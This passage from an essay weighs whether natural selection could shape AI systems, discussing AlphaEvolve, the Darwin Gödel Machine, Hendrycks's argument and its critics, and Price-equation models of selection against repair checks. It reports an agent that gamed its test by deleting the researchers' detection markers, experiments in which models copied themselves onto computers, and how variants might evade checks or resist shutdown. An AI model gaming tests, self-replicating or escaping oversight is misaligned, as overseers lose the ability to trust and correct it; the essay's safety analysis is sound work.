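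With a population of eight models, the best one reached 79.4% on the test within 66 hours, after 82 replacements. With 16 models, the best reached 81.0% after 180 replacements. Doubling the population added only 1.6 percentage points, so most of the improvement probably came from what each model learned rather than from the population's size.

### Language models that write the variants

Another way to combine learning and selection is to let a language model write new versions of a program, and then keep those that do well on a test. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025. It works as follows:

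1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that gives every version a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its collection of earlier versions, favouring high scores but also keeping some variety.
3. It shows the parent and several other good versions, with their scores, to a language model, which proposes changes to the code.
4. It runs the new program and scores it.
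5. It adds promising programs to the collection and returns to the second step.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Since 1969, the best method of this general kind had needed 49. AlphaEvolve also improved the program that assigns jobs to Google's computers, and the improvement recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

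A language model generates variants very differently from random mutation. If one in a million random edits improves a program, but one in 20 of the model's proposals does, then finding an improvement takes about 20 bits of information with random edits and 4.3 bits with the model's proposals. The model supplies nearly 16 of the 20 bits, and the test supplies the rest. Like a human programmer, a language model can also cross a valley in a single step by changing several interdependent parts together.

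Novikov and colleagues tested what each part of the system contributed by removing parts and rerunning it on two mathematical problems. In one version, the language model always worked on the original program, so it could not build on earlier successes. In another, only a smaller language model proposed changes. Both versions did worse than the complete system, so repeated selection matters as well as the quality of the variants.

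The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), applies the same idea to coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and repair software. An agent examines its own failures on a set of programming tasks, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive with its score, and any agent in the archive may later become a parent. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on one benchmark, up from 20%, and 30.7% on another, up from 14.2%.

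The underlying language model did not change during the search, so the improvement came from the code around it, such as better tools for editing files and a step that produced several solutions and chose among them. Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions, which both made less progress. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so agents could not get better at improving agents. In the other, only the newest agent could have offspring.

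The archive seems to help the search get past local peaks. The line that led to the best agent included versions that scored worse than their parents, and a rule that kept only the best agent would have discarded them. Biological populations have no such archive, so a lineage that declines for a while may die out before it can recover.

Engineers can also improve the source of variants directly. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on about 30,000 records from earlier evolutionary searches. The records cover 355 optimisation tasks, and the paper reserves another 16 for testing. It then compares the trained models with the originals in the same kind of search, so that any difference in results reflects the quality of their variants. Like the evolved bias in Kouvaris and colleagues' gene networks, this training probably helps most with problems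 that resemble the training tasks.

### The choice of test

A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per round. This is far faster than the evolution of animals, but much slower than copying software. Most of the time presumably goes into writing and testing code, because a new agent has to attempt many programming tasks before anyone knows whether it is better. AlphaEvolve's speed also depends on how quickly the test can score a program.

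In all of these systems, engineers chose what to reward, ran the test in every round, and made sure that high scores led to more offspring. These systems show how fast selection can work under those conditions, but not that selection happens among AI systems when nobody arranges it, or that it would be equally fast.

Even a deliberate test may select for something its designers did not want. Zhang and colleagues used their system to reduce an agent's false claims that it had run tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these claims.

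Some researchers have tried evolving agents without scoring them. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes simulations at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which thousands of simple agents have to find food and water to survive and reproduce. The agents do not learn during their lives, and their offspring differ from them only by random mutations. Where food and water were far apart, agents with good enough senses evolved to make long journeys between them. This behaviour often disappeared by chance in small worlds, but it appeared reliably in large ones.

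These simulations show that selection can produce useful behaviour without anyone defining it as a goal. However, the researchers built a world in which finding food leads to offspring, and they programmed the agents to reproduce with mutations. The number of copies of an AI system in use depends on customers, companies and the system's own effects, and nobody has to make it depend on any particular ability.

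## Do AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection?

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems would meet biology's three conditions for natural selection: they would differ from one another, later systems would resemble earlier ones, and some would spread more than others. He added that the systems that spread most would probably be selfish, meaning that they would spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intended anything. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males have fathered, and the mothers then mate again sooner. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to weaken safety measures until selection, rather than the designers' wishes, determines what AI agents are like.

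He also expects this to happen quickly, since evolution depends on the number of generations and not on calendar time. He writes that several AI generations could pass within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime. A billion generations in eighty years would mean one every two and a half seconds.

### What varies

Hendrycks expects many different AI agents instead of one dominant agent, because buyers have different needs. One company may instruct its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught breaking it. Today's systems already meet the condition of variation. Developers release models of several sizes, other firms train them further for particular tasks, and users add their own instructions and tools.

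Variation among AI systems has a different origin from variation in living things, which begins with copying errors. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, give an error rate of about one in 100,000 when a cell first copies its DNA, and generally no more than one in ten billion after proofreading and repair. Computers can copy far more accurately. Before copying a file, a computer can calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on the file's entire contents. It then compares this number with the copy's checksum, and if the two differ, it copies the file again. With a 256-bit checksum, a random error has about a one in 10<sup>77</sup> chance of going unnoticed.

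Accidental errors therefore add almost no variation for selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never makes clear what would replace them as a source of variation, or whether the changes would be small or large. Nearly all variation now comes from engineers and training. This fits Ellen's premise that new variants come from learning, but it also means that someone usually has a reason for each change.

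### What is inherited

According to Hendrycks, inheritance requires only that each version of a system resemble the one before it, not copy it exactly. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because engineers reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before.

Yudkowsky had set a much higher bar in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, from November 2007. He was answering Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravitation. Metzger thought that selection would continue wherever resources were limited and competitors could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how much selection there would be. He used an equation by George Price, which in its simplest form is

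change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies a variant leaves, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much *z* and *w* rise and fall together. Suppose half of all AI assistants agree with their users 60% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, and the more agreeable ones leave 10% more copies. The average rate of agreement then rises from 65% to 65.24% in one round. If no new variants appear, the average can never pass 70%, because at that point all the assistants would be equally agreeable.

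According to the LessWrong wiki's summary of the essay, strong cumulative selection needs large differences in both the trait and fitness, and a close link between them that persists over many generations. It also needs accurate inheritance, a steady supply of new variation, and frequent births. People tend to assume that competition or reproduction automatically brings all of these conditions.

Corporations compete, and some produce spin-offs, but a spin-off inherits only part of its parent's character. Suppose it keeps 80% of whatever distinguished its parent from the average company. The gains from selection then fade almost as fast as they build up, and their total never exceeds four times the gain from a single round. If it kept 99.9%, the limit would be 999 times that gain.

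Self-replicating nanodevices, machines built from individual molecules, could be designed not to evolve. Their designers could give every new device a digital copy of the original instructions, checked for errors. A fault in one device would then not be passed on to the devices it built, so selection could not accumulate changes.

AI systems resemble both of Yudkowsky's examples. Copies of a finished model are like the nanodevices, because they inherit everything and add nothing new. A model trained from scratch is more like a spin-off. A habit that its predecessor got from the training data will probably return when engineers reuse the data, but a quirk from the random starting weights will not. Further training of an existing model probably comes closest to biological inheritance, since most of what the model learned survives while some of it changes. Selection could accumulate there for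 many rounds if developers kept building on the same weights.

Hendrycks is right that fast development does not by itself prevent inheritance. If each monthly version keeps 99% of what distinguished the last one, about 89% remains after a year. But he treats any resemblance between versions above zero as enough, although Price's equation implies that a weak resemblance allows little selection.

### What is copied more

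AI systems spread by being useful and, Hendrycks argues, by merely seeming useful, for example when they tell users what they want to hear. Being hard to switch off also helps a system persist. If a company could remove one system in an afternoon but relies on another for its payroll and deliveries, it will probably keep the second.

A difference in copying counts as selection only if the variant's own traits help cause it. Hendrycks compares AI systems to web browsers, including Internet Explorer, which had an advantage for years because Microsoft prevented users from removing it. Its wide use was therefore a poor guide to its quality. People eventually left it for better browsers, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's code thus spread into a rival company's product, and Microsoft's old browser code largely disappeared.

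Selection can act on versions of a language model even if it hardly acts on the individual copies that are running. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, denies that deployed models have any link between behaviour and copying. Boudry argues that a model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone, whereas a moth's false eyespots affect how many descendants it has. This is nearly true of a single conversation, but over millions of conversations a tendency to flatter people can raise a model's ratings and sales, which developers use to decide which version to keep and build on.

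Selection may not require frequent deaths. In a 2004 exchange, Yudkowsky listed frequent death among the conditions for selection because it frees up resources. Metzger (2004) replied in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence* that many single-celled organisms have no fixed lifespan and still evolve. A variant that survives without multiplying also becomes a smaller share of the population as others multiply. Even if deaths are necessary, AI companies retire old models to free up processors for new ones.

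### How long is a generation?

A generation of machine selection, as in the formula for fixation, is one round in which differences between variants change how many copies each has. Starting another million identical copies of a model is therefore not a generation. The length of a generation depends on what is competing. The table shows how long the 768 rounds from Yudkowsky's example would take for six kinds of competitor.

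| What competes | What decides which spreads | Assumed time per round | 768 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | Orders from data centres | 2 years | 1,500 years |
| Large models trained from scratch | Choices of developers and customers | 4 months | 256 years |
| Models with further training | Choices of users | 1 month | 64 years |
| Instructions and small pieces of code | Results in use | 1 day | 2.1 years |
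| Coding agents in an automated search | A test | 4 hours | 4 months |
| Programs that copy themselves | Success in finding computers | 1 hour | 1 month |

The four-hour figure comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, and leading developers now replace their best models every few months. The other times are rough guesses. If a new generation of large models arrives every four months, an eighty-year human lifetime contains 240 generations. Hendrycks's figure of a billion generations could apply only to programs whose success or failure is clear within seconds.

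Advantages may be much larger than 3%, which would shorten all of these times. But large models also form a very small population, in which luck would decide most contests where one model has a 3% advantage. If fifty models compete and one has that advantage, Kimura's formula gives it about a 6% chance of taking over, compared with 2% for a model with no advantage.

Rounds of selection might become shorter as AI systems take over the development of new ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models lead a growing share of its AI research, although people still supervise them. Automation can remove the time people spend writing code and planning experiments, but training runs would still take time, and customers would still need time to find out which model serves them better.

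It is also unclear where one competitor ends and another begins. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that a single AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that start on demand, do one task and stop. The part that persists may be the weights, the program that calls the models, or the notes the models leave for later runs. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want regulators to assess the whole system around a model, not just the model. They also ask for measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when a system has become able to evolve.

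### One system as a population of parts

Ellen argues that selection would act even in a world with a single AI in charge, because the AI's hardware parts are a population. They wear out and need replacing, and some would be better than others at getting maintained and reproduced. According to Ellen, anyone who denies that the AI would evolve has to assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever has any advantage.

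The sceptic doesn't need to prove that much. For selection to work, an advantage also has to be large enough to matter relative to chance, and it has to be heritable. A lucky flaw in a chip is not heritable if the factory builds every replacement from a design file.

Inheritance can still happen without a design file. Suppose the system uses old sensors to calibrate new ones, and one sensor reports less wear than there is. The sensors it calibrates will have the same error. If the system replaces parts only when they report wear, these sensors will also stay in service longer and calibrate more successors. The error is then heritable and causes its own spread, although nobody designed it and no file contains it. Regularly checking the sensors against an independent standard would stop the error from being passed on. Ellen's argument therefore applies to parts that help make or adjust their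 successors, and is much weaker for parts that come from a protected file.

Selection might also act on parts that never reproduce. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can undergo Darwinian evolution even if its members leave no offspring, because their interactions with the environment change which variants remain. This supports Ellen's view that hardware can count as a population. However, if durable parts only outlast the rest, selection will run out of variants unless something keeps supplying new ones.

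The human body is a population of cells, and cells with harmful mutations sometimes multiply and cause cancer. But Boudry and Friederich count cell growth within an organism as only a marginal case of natural selection, because a cell's survival usually doesn't depend on its fitness. Most cells divide in response to signals from the body. Whether a unified AI could keep its parts under similar control depends on how well it could correct them, not simply on whether it has parts.

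### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could meet the three minimal conditions, but argue that much less follows from this than Hendrycks thinks. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 idea of a "Darwinian space", in which populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. These include how accurately traits are inherited, how smooth the fitness landscape is, and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they multiply but do not mutate.

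Two of the differences they find between AI and typical Darwinian evolution matter less than they suggest. They say that natural selection "loses traction" when developers share improvements across lineages, and that engineers make large leaps where evolution takes small steps. But bacteria also share genes across lineages, which is partly how resistance to the antibiotic colistin spread around the world. Sharing means that selection acts more on pieces of code and less on whole systems. Large leaps change the variation available to selection, but some designs will still spread more than others.

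Their main argument concerns who does the selecting. Dogs meet all the conditions for natural selection because they vary, their traits are heritable, and some have more puppies than others. Yet people have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference is crucial to his prediction, because he establishes that selection will occur in the broad sense, which includes breeding, and then predicts results typical of blind selection.

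By their definition, a species is domesticated when people control its reproduction. AI systems have been domesticated so far, because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

This is a good objection to Hendrycks, because selection in the broad sense doesn't favour any particular kind of character. Anyone who argues that selection will make AI selfish therefore has to show that the actual conditions for getting copied reward selfishness. Hendrycks tries to show this by pointing to competition. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation has become much safer in a competitive market. Passengers care about safety, so aviation companies compete by publishing their safety records and investigating every accident, and regulation has helped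 too. The comparison works for dangers that customers and regulators can see, such as plane crashes, but a user may never find out that an assistant flattered or misled her.

Darwin described what he called unconscious selection, a case between deliberate breeding and blind selection. Farmers who kept their best animals changed the breed over time without planning to. The market for AI may work the same way. Each customer chooses deliberately, but together they may favour a trait that none of them wanted or noticed, and the selection would be blind to that trait.

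### The dispute over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control. They think current trends may soon produce evolvable AI.

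According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, researchers also doubt that breeding would keep AI safe. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as fur colour or milk taste, which do not affect whether people can control the animals. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, the trait that has allowed people to control other species. The researchers expect this selection to make AI systems more likely to deceive people and escape control.

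Boudry replied later in 2026, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that ability does not bring a wish to dominate. Chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. The example shows that a system can gain skill without gaining ambition, but a chess program can only choose chess moves. An agent that writes software, sends messages and spends money has many more ways to escape control if it ever acts against its users' wishes.

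Müller and colleagues had also objected that no central breeder exists. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and while its developer may select for obedience, others may select for holding users' attention or evading filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced our crops and breeds without a central plan, and their different tastes led to many kinds of dog. He accepts that people may breed harmful AI systems, but attributes the harm to their intentions rather than to blind evolution. That distinction offers little reassurance about whether selection will produce dangerous systems. It does matter for the remedy, because laws can restrain breeders but have no effect on a process without them.

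The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite themselves in an open-ended search, so Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people wrote the programming tests that determine which agents have offspring. He contrasts the system with Tierra, a virtual world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there although nobody had rewarded them. Boudry is right on this point, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cannot copy themselves outside the experiment, however inventive they become.

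Müller, Steels and Szathmáry gave the best answer to Boudry in their July 2026 *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. A system that fails badly once in 100,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure, but will fail about a hundred times in ten million uses. Müller and colleagues add that making a system more useful tends to make it harder to control, so breeders cannot simply choose the safest one.

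Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that breeders never knew what was happening inside their animals either. Dog breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about genes. This reply is fair if the only problem is ignorance of the mechanism, but weaker if an AI system, unlike a dog, can behave differently when someone is testing it.

Boudry and Friederich considered this possibility and found the argument close to circular, because a system that hides its selfish aims must already be selfish. But selection can start without such aims, as long as some variants beat the test, as the Darwin Gödel Machine agent did when it removed the researchers' markers. If variants differ in how well their faults escape a test, and breeders copy whatever passes, hidden faults can accumulate even if no system aims to hide them. Boudry and Friederich are right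 that this would have to continue over many generations without the designers noticing and responding.

### Copying without permission

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems selfish and hard to remove if they became feral, like animals that escape and breed on their own. Such systems would copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. Boudry thinks a release like this will probably happen at some point, through an accident or a malicious person, but he doesn't expect it to end in catastrophe.

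Tests suggest that AI systems' ability to copy themselves is no longer the main obstacle. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and others in which they broke into computers and copied themselves onto them. The UK AI Security Institute tests the separate skills a system would need to replicate, such as obtaining computing power, and models have become much better at them. These experiments were controlled, so they do not show that a population of such systems could survive for long while people tried to shut it down.

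Copying alone would also not lead to much evolution. If every copy is exact, selection can at most sort the existing variants, and it stops once the best one has taken over. This could still be dangerous if one variant in a thousand is much better at spreading. Cumulative selection would also require the copies to change and pass the changes on. Language models can already rewrite the programs that run them. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes another possibility from the work of Müller and colleagues, in which a model predicts what it needs to replicate, then finds suitable code and adds it to itself. Bacteria also acquire resistance genes from other lineages, but they can't search for the genes they need.

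Boudry and Friederich suggest that even then selection might not be blind, because highly intelligent systems would plan their own improvement. They ask why such systems would submit to a bumbling process of trial and error. But, as Ellen's first premise implies, selection can affect competing systems even if they don't submit to it. However carefully each system plans its successors, the plans that lead to more copies will become more common. To prevent this, the systems would have to agree on limits to copying and enforce them, or one system would have to control how all the others reproduce. If one system had that control, a machine would be the breeder, and the traits it selected for would depend on its goals.

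## How much can selection change machines that learn and are corrected?

AI systems can change between one round of copying and the next, because they keep learning and because people repair them. The simple form of Price's equation leaves such changes out. The full Price equation adds a term for them:

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*w̄*

As before, *z* is a variant's trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Δ*z* is the average trait of a variant's copies minus the variant's own trait, and E is the average over all variants. The covariance term gives the change due to selection. The other term gives the change during transmission, which includes learning, repair and copying errors.

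Suppose *z* measures how strongly an AI system resists being switched off. Half of all systems score 0 and leave 1.00 copies each, and half score 1 and leave 1.03. The covariance between score and number of copies is 0.0075 and the average number of copies is 1.015, so selection raises the average score by about 0.0074, from 0.5 to 0.5074. If developers also retrain every new copy and lower its score by 0.01, the average falls to 0.4974 instead. Selection is strongest when the two variants are about equally common, so the same correction also outweighs selection in every later round.

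If nobody measures the trait and retraining doesn't happen to affect it, only the selection term remains. The odds in favour of the resistant variant then grow by 3% per round, and after 100 rounds it makes up 95% of all systems.

### How good the checks have to be

In practice, developers are more likely to find and repair some of the faulty systems than to shift every copy slightly. If they repair a share *c* of the carriers in each round, the variant dies out only if

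(1 + *s*)(1 − *c*) < 1

so *c* has to be larger than *s*/(1 + *s*). The table gives this threshold for several advantages.

| Copies left by carriers, compared with others | Share of carriers that checks must repair per round |
|---|---|
| 3% more | 2.9% |
| 10% more | 9% |
| Twice as many | 50% |
| Ten times as many | 90% |
| A hundred times as many | 99% |

If 1% of carriers are repaired each round, a variant with a 3% advantage still spreads until it settles at about 66% of the population. But modest checks can hold back a modest advantage for as long as they keep working. Large advantages, which are plausible for software, are more worrying.

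Checks also change what selection favours. Suppose half of all systems carry a harmful trait that gives them a 3% advantage. A check repairs half of the detectable carriers in each round, but one carrier in a hundred has a form of the trait that the check can't detect, and its copies inherit that form. Within seven rounds, carriers fall from 50% of the population to about 1%, so the check seems to have worked. By then, more than half of the remaining carriers are undetectable, and they still have their 3% advantage. About 170 rounds later, undetectable carriers make up half the population.

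Ellen expects this to happen in fully autonomous AI. *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, a longer version of Ellen's argument, predicts that selection would tend to produce harmful functions that the built-in checks fail to detect. It also explains that comparing a program with a stored copy is not enough, because a program that matches the copy exactly can still produce a harmful output when given an unusual input.

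### A billion updates per generation

Pope has estimated how much faster learning is than selection. If a brain makes two updates per second and a human generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns enters human culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Pope considers this estimate conservative, because a brain update probably gains more information than a step of evolution.

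Pope uses the ratio to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. In his view, humans began to use a huge wasted resource once they could pass on what they had learned. He sees no similar reserve in AI development, because developers already use most of their computing power for training and much less for comparing designs. He doubts, for example, that OpenAI used as much computing power to tune the design of GPT-4 as it did for the final training run.

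*We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, a response to Pope, calls part of his argument misleading about evolutionary history. In the passage it quotes, Pope claims that what animals learn is lost at the end of each generation. But young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching older ones, and many songbirds learn their songs from adults. Many species pass on a little knowledge, so if doing this brought such enormous gains, it is strange that only one built a civilisation on it. This is a good objection to Pope's explanation of human history, but it does not show that selection is as fast as learning.

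Another problem with his ratio is that it counts steps, and a thousand steps may produce little lasting change. Perreault found that over a thousand years, human technologies changed only about six times as much as animal bodies. The two measures are not quite comparable, since a tool can become much better without changing its size, but six is far less than 100,000.

A more basic difficulty is that, in the Price equation, learning affects the average of a trait only if it moves that trait in a consistent direction. A billion updates may make a system better at programming while its resistance to being switched off rises in some copies and falls in others. These changes in resistance cancel out in the transmission term, so whether the average rises or falls still depends on selection.

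### Selection among learned variants

Changes that cancel out on average can still strengthen selection, because they give it more variation to act on. If the number of copies rises by a fixed amount with each extra point of score, the selection term is proportional to the variance of the scores. Learning that triples the spread of scores therefore makes selection nine times as strong, provided that copies inherit the differences. Ellen makes this point without the mathematics, writing that evolution "feeds off the learning" inside the machines. Learning can also weaken selection, as in the hiding effect, where it brings all variants to nearly the same behaviour and leaves little variation to select on.

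Ellen uses *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces in cats, as an example of how selection can exploit a more capable system. Infected rats lose their normal fear of the smell of cats and may even approach it. If a cat then eats the rat, the parasite can complete its life cycle. The parasite cannot plan, and it did not have to evolve eyes, legs or a brain to reach the cat, because the rat already had them. A small change in an AI system could similarly redirect abilities that the system gained by learning. But *Toxoplasma* had a very long time to evolve, so the example doesn't show how quickly machines might change.

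### A slow check on fast learners

The essayist Gwern thinks selection among learners is useful. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having two levels. A fast process learns from signals that are easy to measure but may be misleading, and a slow process removes whatever fails in the end. A company, for example, may plan by counting its daily users, but if those users never bring in any money, it eventually goes bankrupt, however many it has.

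Bankruptcy gives a company only one bit of feedback on millions or billions of decisions. Gwern contrasts this with PILCO, a method that builds a model of its surroundings and can learn to balance a pole on a cart in about ten attempts. Standard methods may struggle to do this in 10,000. But PILCO needs so much computation that it works only on simple problems. A learner with a wrong model or reward can also get steadily better at the wrong thing.

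Gwern's main example from AI is an experiment that Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2018. Thirty agents learned to play capture the flag in teams, in a video game based on *Quake*. The aim was to win, but it is hard to tell from a win or a loss which of thousands of moves were good. Each agent therefore learned from points for events during the game, such as capturing a flag. An agent that learned only from points might collect many while its team lost, so the researchers also judged agents by whether they won, and replaced weaker ones with mutated versions of stronger ones. The mutations changed how many points each event was worth to an agent, so selection gradually made the points a better guide to winning.

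The slow process that Gwern calls unbiased is unbiased only with respect to whatever decides survival. In the experiment, survival depended on winning, because the researchers had chosen that criterion. Among AI systems in general, it depends on getting copied. If developers train a system to be honest but dishonest systems leave more copies, selection will gradually undo the honesty. The mechanism that reassures Gwern therefore also worries Ellen, and which of them is right about a given system depends on whether the traits that get it copied are also the traits people want.

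Gwern also uses traditional cultures to explain when selection achieves very little. Large cultures last for centuries, their survival rarely depends on any one custom, and their customs keep changing as people follow fashions and borrow from neighbours. Selection can do little more than remove some of the most harmful changes. In Gwern's view, traditional farming worked fairly well because farmers got regular feedback from their harvests, while most traditional medicine didn't work. Selection among AI systems may be similarly weak if each new model differs from the last in many ways that don't affect how often people copy it.

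### How bodies control their cells

Animals had to solve a similar problem long ago. A human body contains some 30 trillion cells, which mutate as they divide, and a cell that divides faster than its neighbours can replace them. Yet the cells usually cooperate for decades. By a common estimate, they divide about 10<sup>16</sup> times in a lifetime. About one person in five gets cancer, so there is roughly one cancer for every 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> divisions.

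Part of the explanation is that every body starts as a single cell, which biologists call the single-cell bottleneck. All the body's cells therefore begin with nearly identical genes, so selection among them has very little variation to act on. A child also can't inherit a mixture of cooperative and selfish cells. If the fertilised egg carries a harmful mutation, every cell inherits it, and the embryo may not survive.

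In mammals, the cells that will produce eggs or sperm, called the germ line, separate from the other cells early in the embryo's development. So a mutation in a liver cell may spread through the liver, but it cannot reach the next generation. The body also limits how long most mutations last. In the lining of the gut, a few stem cells supply all the other cells, which fall off within about a week, taking their mutations with them.

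Many damaged cells destroy themselves. The immune system kills some of the abnormal cells that remain, a process called immune surveillance. People who take drugs to suppress their immune system after an organ transplant get cancer about twice as often as other people, partly because they are less able to fight viruses that cause it.

These safeguards limit selection without stopping it. In middle-aged people, mutant cells that outcompete their neighbours often cover a large part of the oesophagus, usually without harm. In a cancer, further mutation and selection can produce cells that ignore the body's signals, avoid immune cells and resist drugs. But the tumour normally dies with the patient, so the next patient's cancer has to evolve these abilities again.

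A few cancers have escaped this limit. Tasmanian devils, which are marsupials, infect each other with tumour cells when they bite one another. Biologists first saw this disease in 1996, and it has since killed most of the devils in many areas. A similar cancer has spread among dogs for thousands of years, mainly through mating. Because the cells pass directly from one animal to another, neither the single-cell bottleneck nor the germ line stops them.

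### Resetting machines that learn

Engineers can imitate the single-cell bottleneck by regularly reinstalling every machine from a protected master copy. This works even against traits that nobody can detect. If one machine in a thousand carries an unknown variant with a 3% advantage, about 2.4 in a thousand will carry it after 30 rounds. Reinstalling then removes it from every machine.

The protection fails if the variant gets into the master copy, which could happen if developers train the next version on the output of the most successful machines. It also fails if the variant survives in something the reset does not change, such as the settings of a badly calibrated sensor. Code that passes between machines can reinfect them after a reset, so they would need to be reset together or kept apart until all were clean.

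A drawback of resets is that they erase what the machines have learned. Pope treats the loss of learning at death as a serious flaw in animal evolution, but death also prevents selection among an animal's cells from accumulating over many generations. Developers who want their systems to learn continuously for years have to give up some of the similar protection that resets provide.

A commenter on Ellen's longer post proposed a compromise in which an AI would keep redundant copies of the core containing its goals, so that this core never changed, while the systems it controlled could still adapt. That would protect the core from copying errors, but the core would still have to judge everything that did change. Ellen says a controller has to detect what is happening, model it, predict its effects, compare them with what is safe, and correct them. Because it can observe and influence only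 a tiny part of the physical world, its control will always be incomplete. Ellen accepts that this isn't decisive, since what matters is whether more control is possible than is necessary.

### Would selection remove the safeguards?

Ellen also argues that immune systems are a misleading precedent for safeguards that protect people from machines. Selection maintains immune systems because animals without them leave fewer offspring, but these safeguards would reduce how much the machines reproduce. Ellen compares them to a faulty immune system that kills useful gut bacteria, and expects selection to remove them.

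How much selection can change these machines depends on who controls the copying. As long as people choose which systems to copy, safeguards can be an advantage, just as good brakes help to sell cars. The argument that selection would remove safeguards is much stronger for machines that reproduce without people, because they would gain nothing from safeguards that benefit only humans. This is also the condition under which Boudry and Friederich think AI could become a grave danger.

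Even then, the safeguards could persist. Suppose they use 1% of a machine's resources, so that machines without them leave 1% more copies. If the machines also check each other and repair more than 1% of those without safeguards in each round, the safeguards will persist. Ellen is probably right about which way selection would push autonomous machines, but the result also depends on how strongly correction opposes it.

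### Hundreds of years or billions

Ellen's estimate of at most hundreds of years until human extinction starts from the 3.4 billion years that life took to produce a species that could kill all humans. Ellen gives four reasons why machines would take much less time:

1. They would start with abilities taken from humans, through training data and engineers' designs.
2. Code would spread in milliseconds, and new hardware would take only weeks to build.
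3. The machines would learn and act faster than people, so their effects on the world would grow faster.
4. The present world is far from ideal for machines, so they would change it in larger steps than humans have.

Ellen says that these factors compound over time, but gives no rate for any of them. If hardware reproduced in two weeks instead of 20 years, the speedup of about 520 times would reduce 3.4 billion years to 6.5 million. Reaching 500 years would take a further speedup of about 13,000 times. One also can't simply multiply the factors, because copying is rarely the slowest part of a round of selection. The starting figure of 3.4 billion years is doubtful too, because for most of that time all living things were microbes, which already had short generations. In a shorter essay, *evolution is dumb and slow right*, Ellen says that nobody can guess the rate of machine evolution from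 the rate of biological evolution.

Ellen also makes an argument based on energy. According to the longer post, the energy used by technology has grown exponentially for about a thousand years, and if this continues, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. Lead melts at 327 °C. By a rough calculation, keeping the whole surface that hot would take about two million terawatts of waste heat, 100,000 times the roughly 20 terawatts people use now. Energy use would have to grow by about 2.9% a year to reach that level in 400 years. At 2% it would take almost 600 years, and at 1% more than 1,100.

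Factories run entirely by people would produce the same heat, so this argument isn't evidence about selection. Growth would have to stop long before lead melted, because ordinary computer chips fail at much lower temperatures. The calculation shows that energy use on Earth can't grow exponentially for many more centuries, but not what will end the growth.

Ellen admits in the post and the comments to lacking the expertise to calculate actual rates. Ellen's mentor Forrest Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg had planned to discuss the reasoning at a workshop, but other discussions distracted them.

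The admission in the comments came after a reader pointed out that a prediction of this kind is of little use without a time scale, since the laws of thermodynamics also make human extinction inevitable. The reader agreed that a very large system might eventually produce AIs that cared only about their own spread. But the reader thought selection would probably be so weak, and superintelligent AIs so good at preventing errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the sun dies. Ellen asked whether it was wise to rely on intuition when everyone's life was at stake. That is a fair question, but it also applies to the figure of "hundreds of years".

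### Turning the intuitions into estimates

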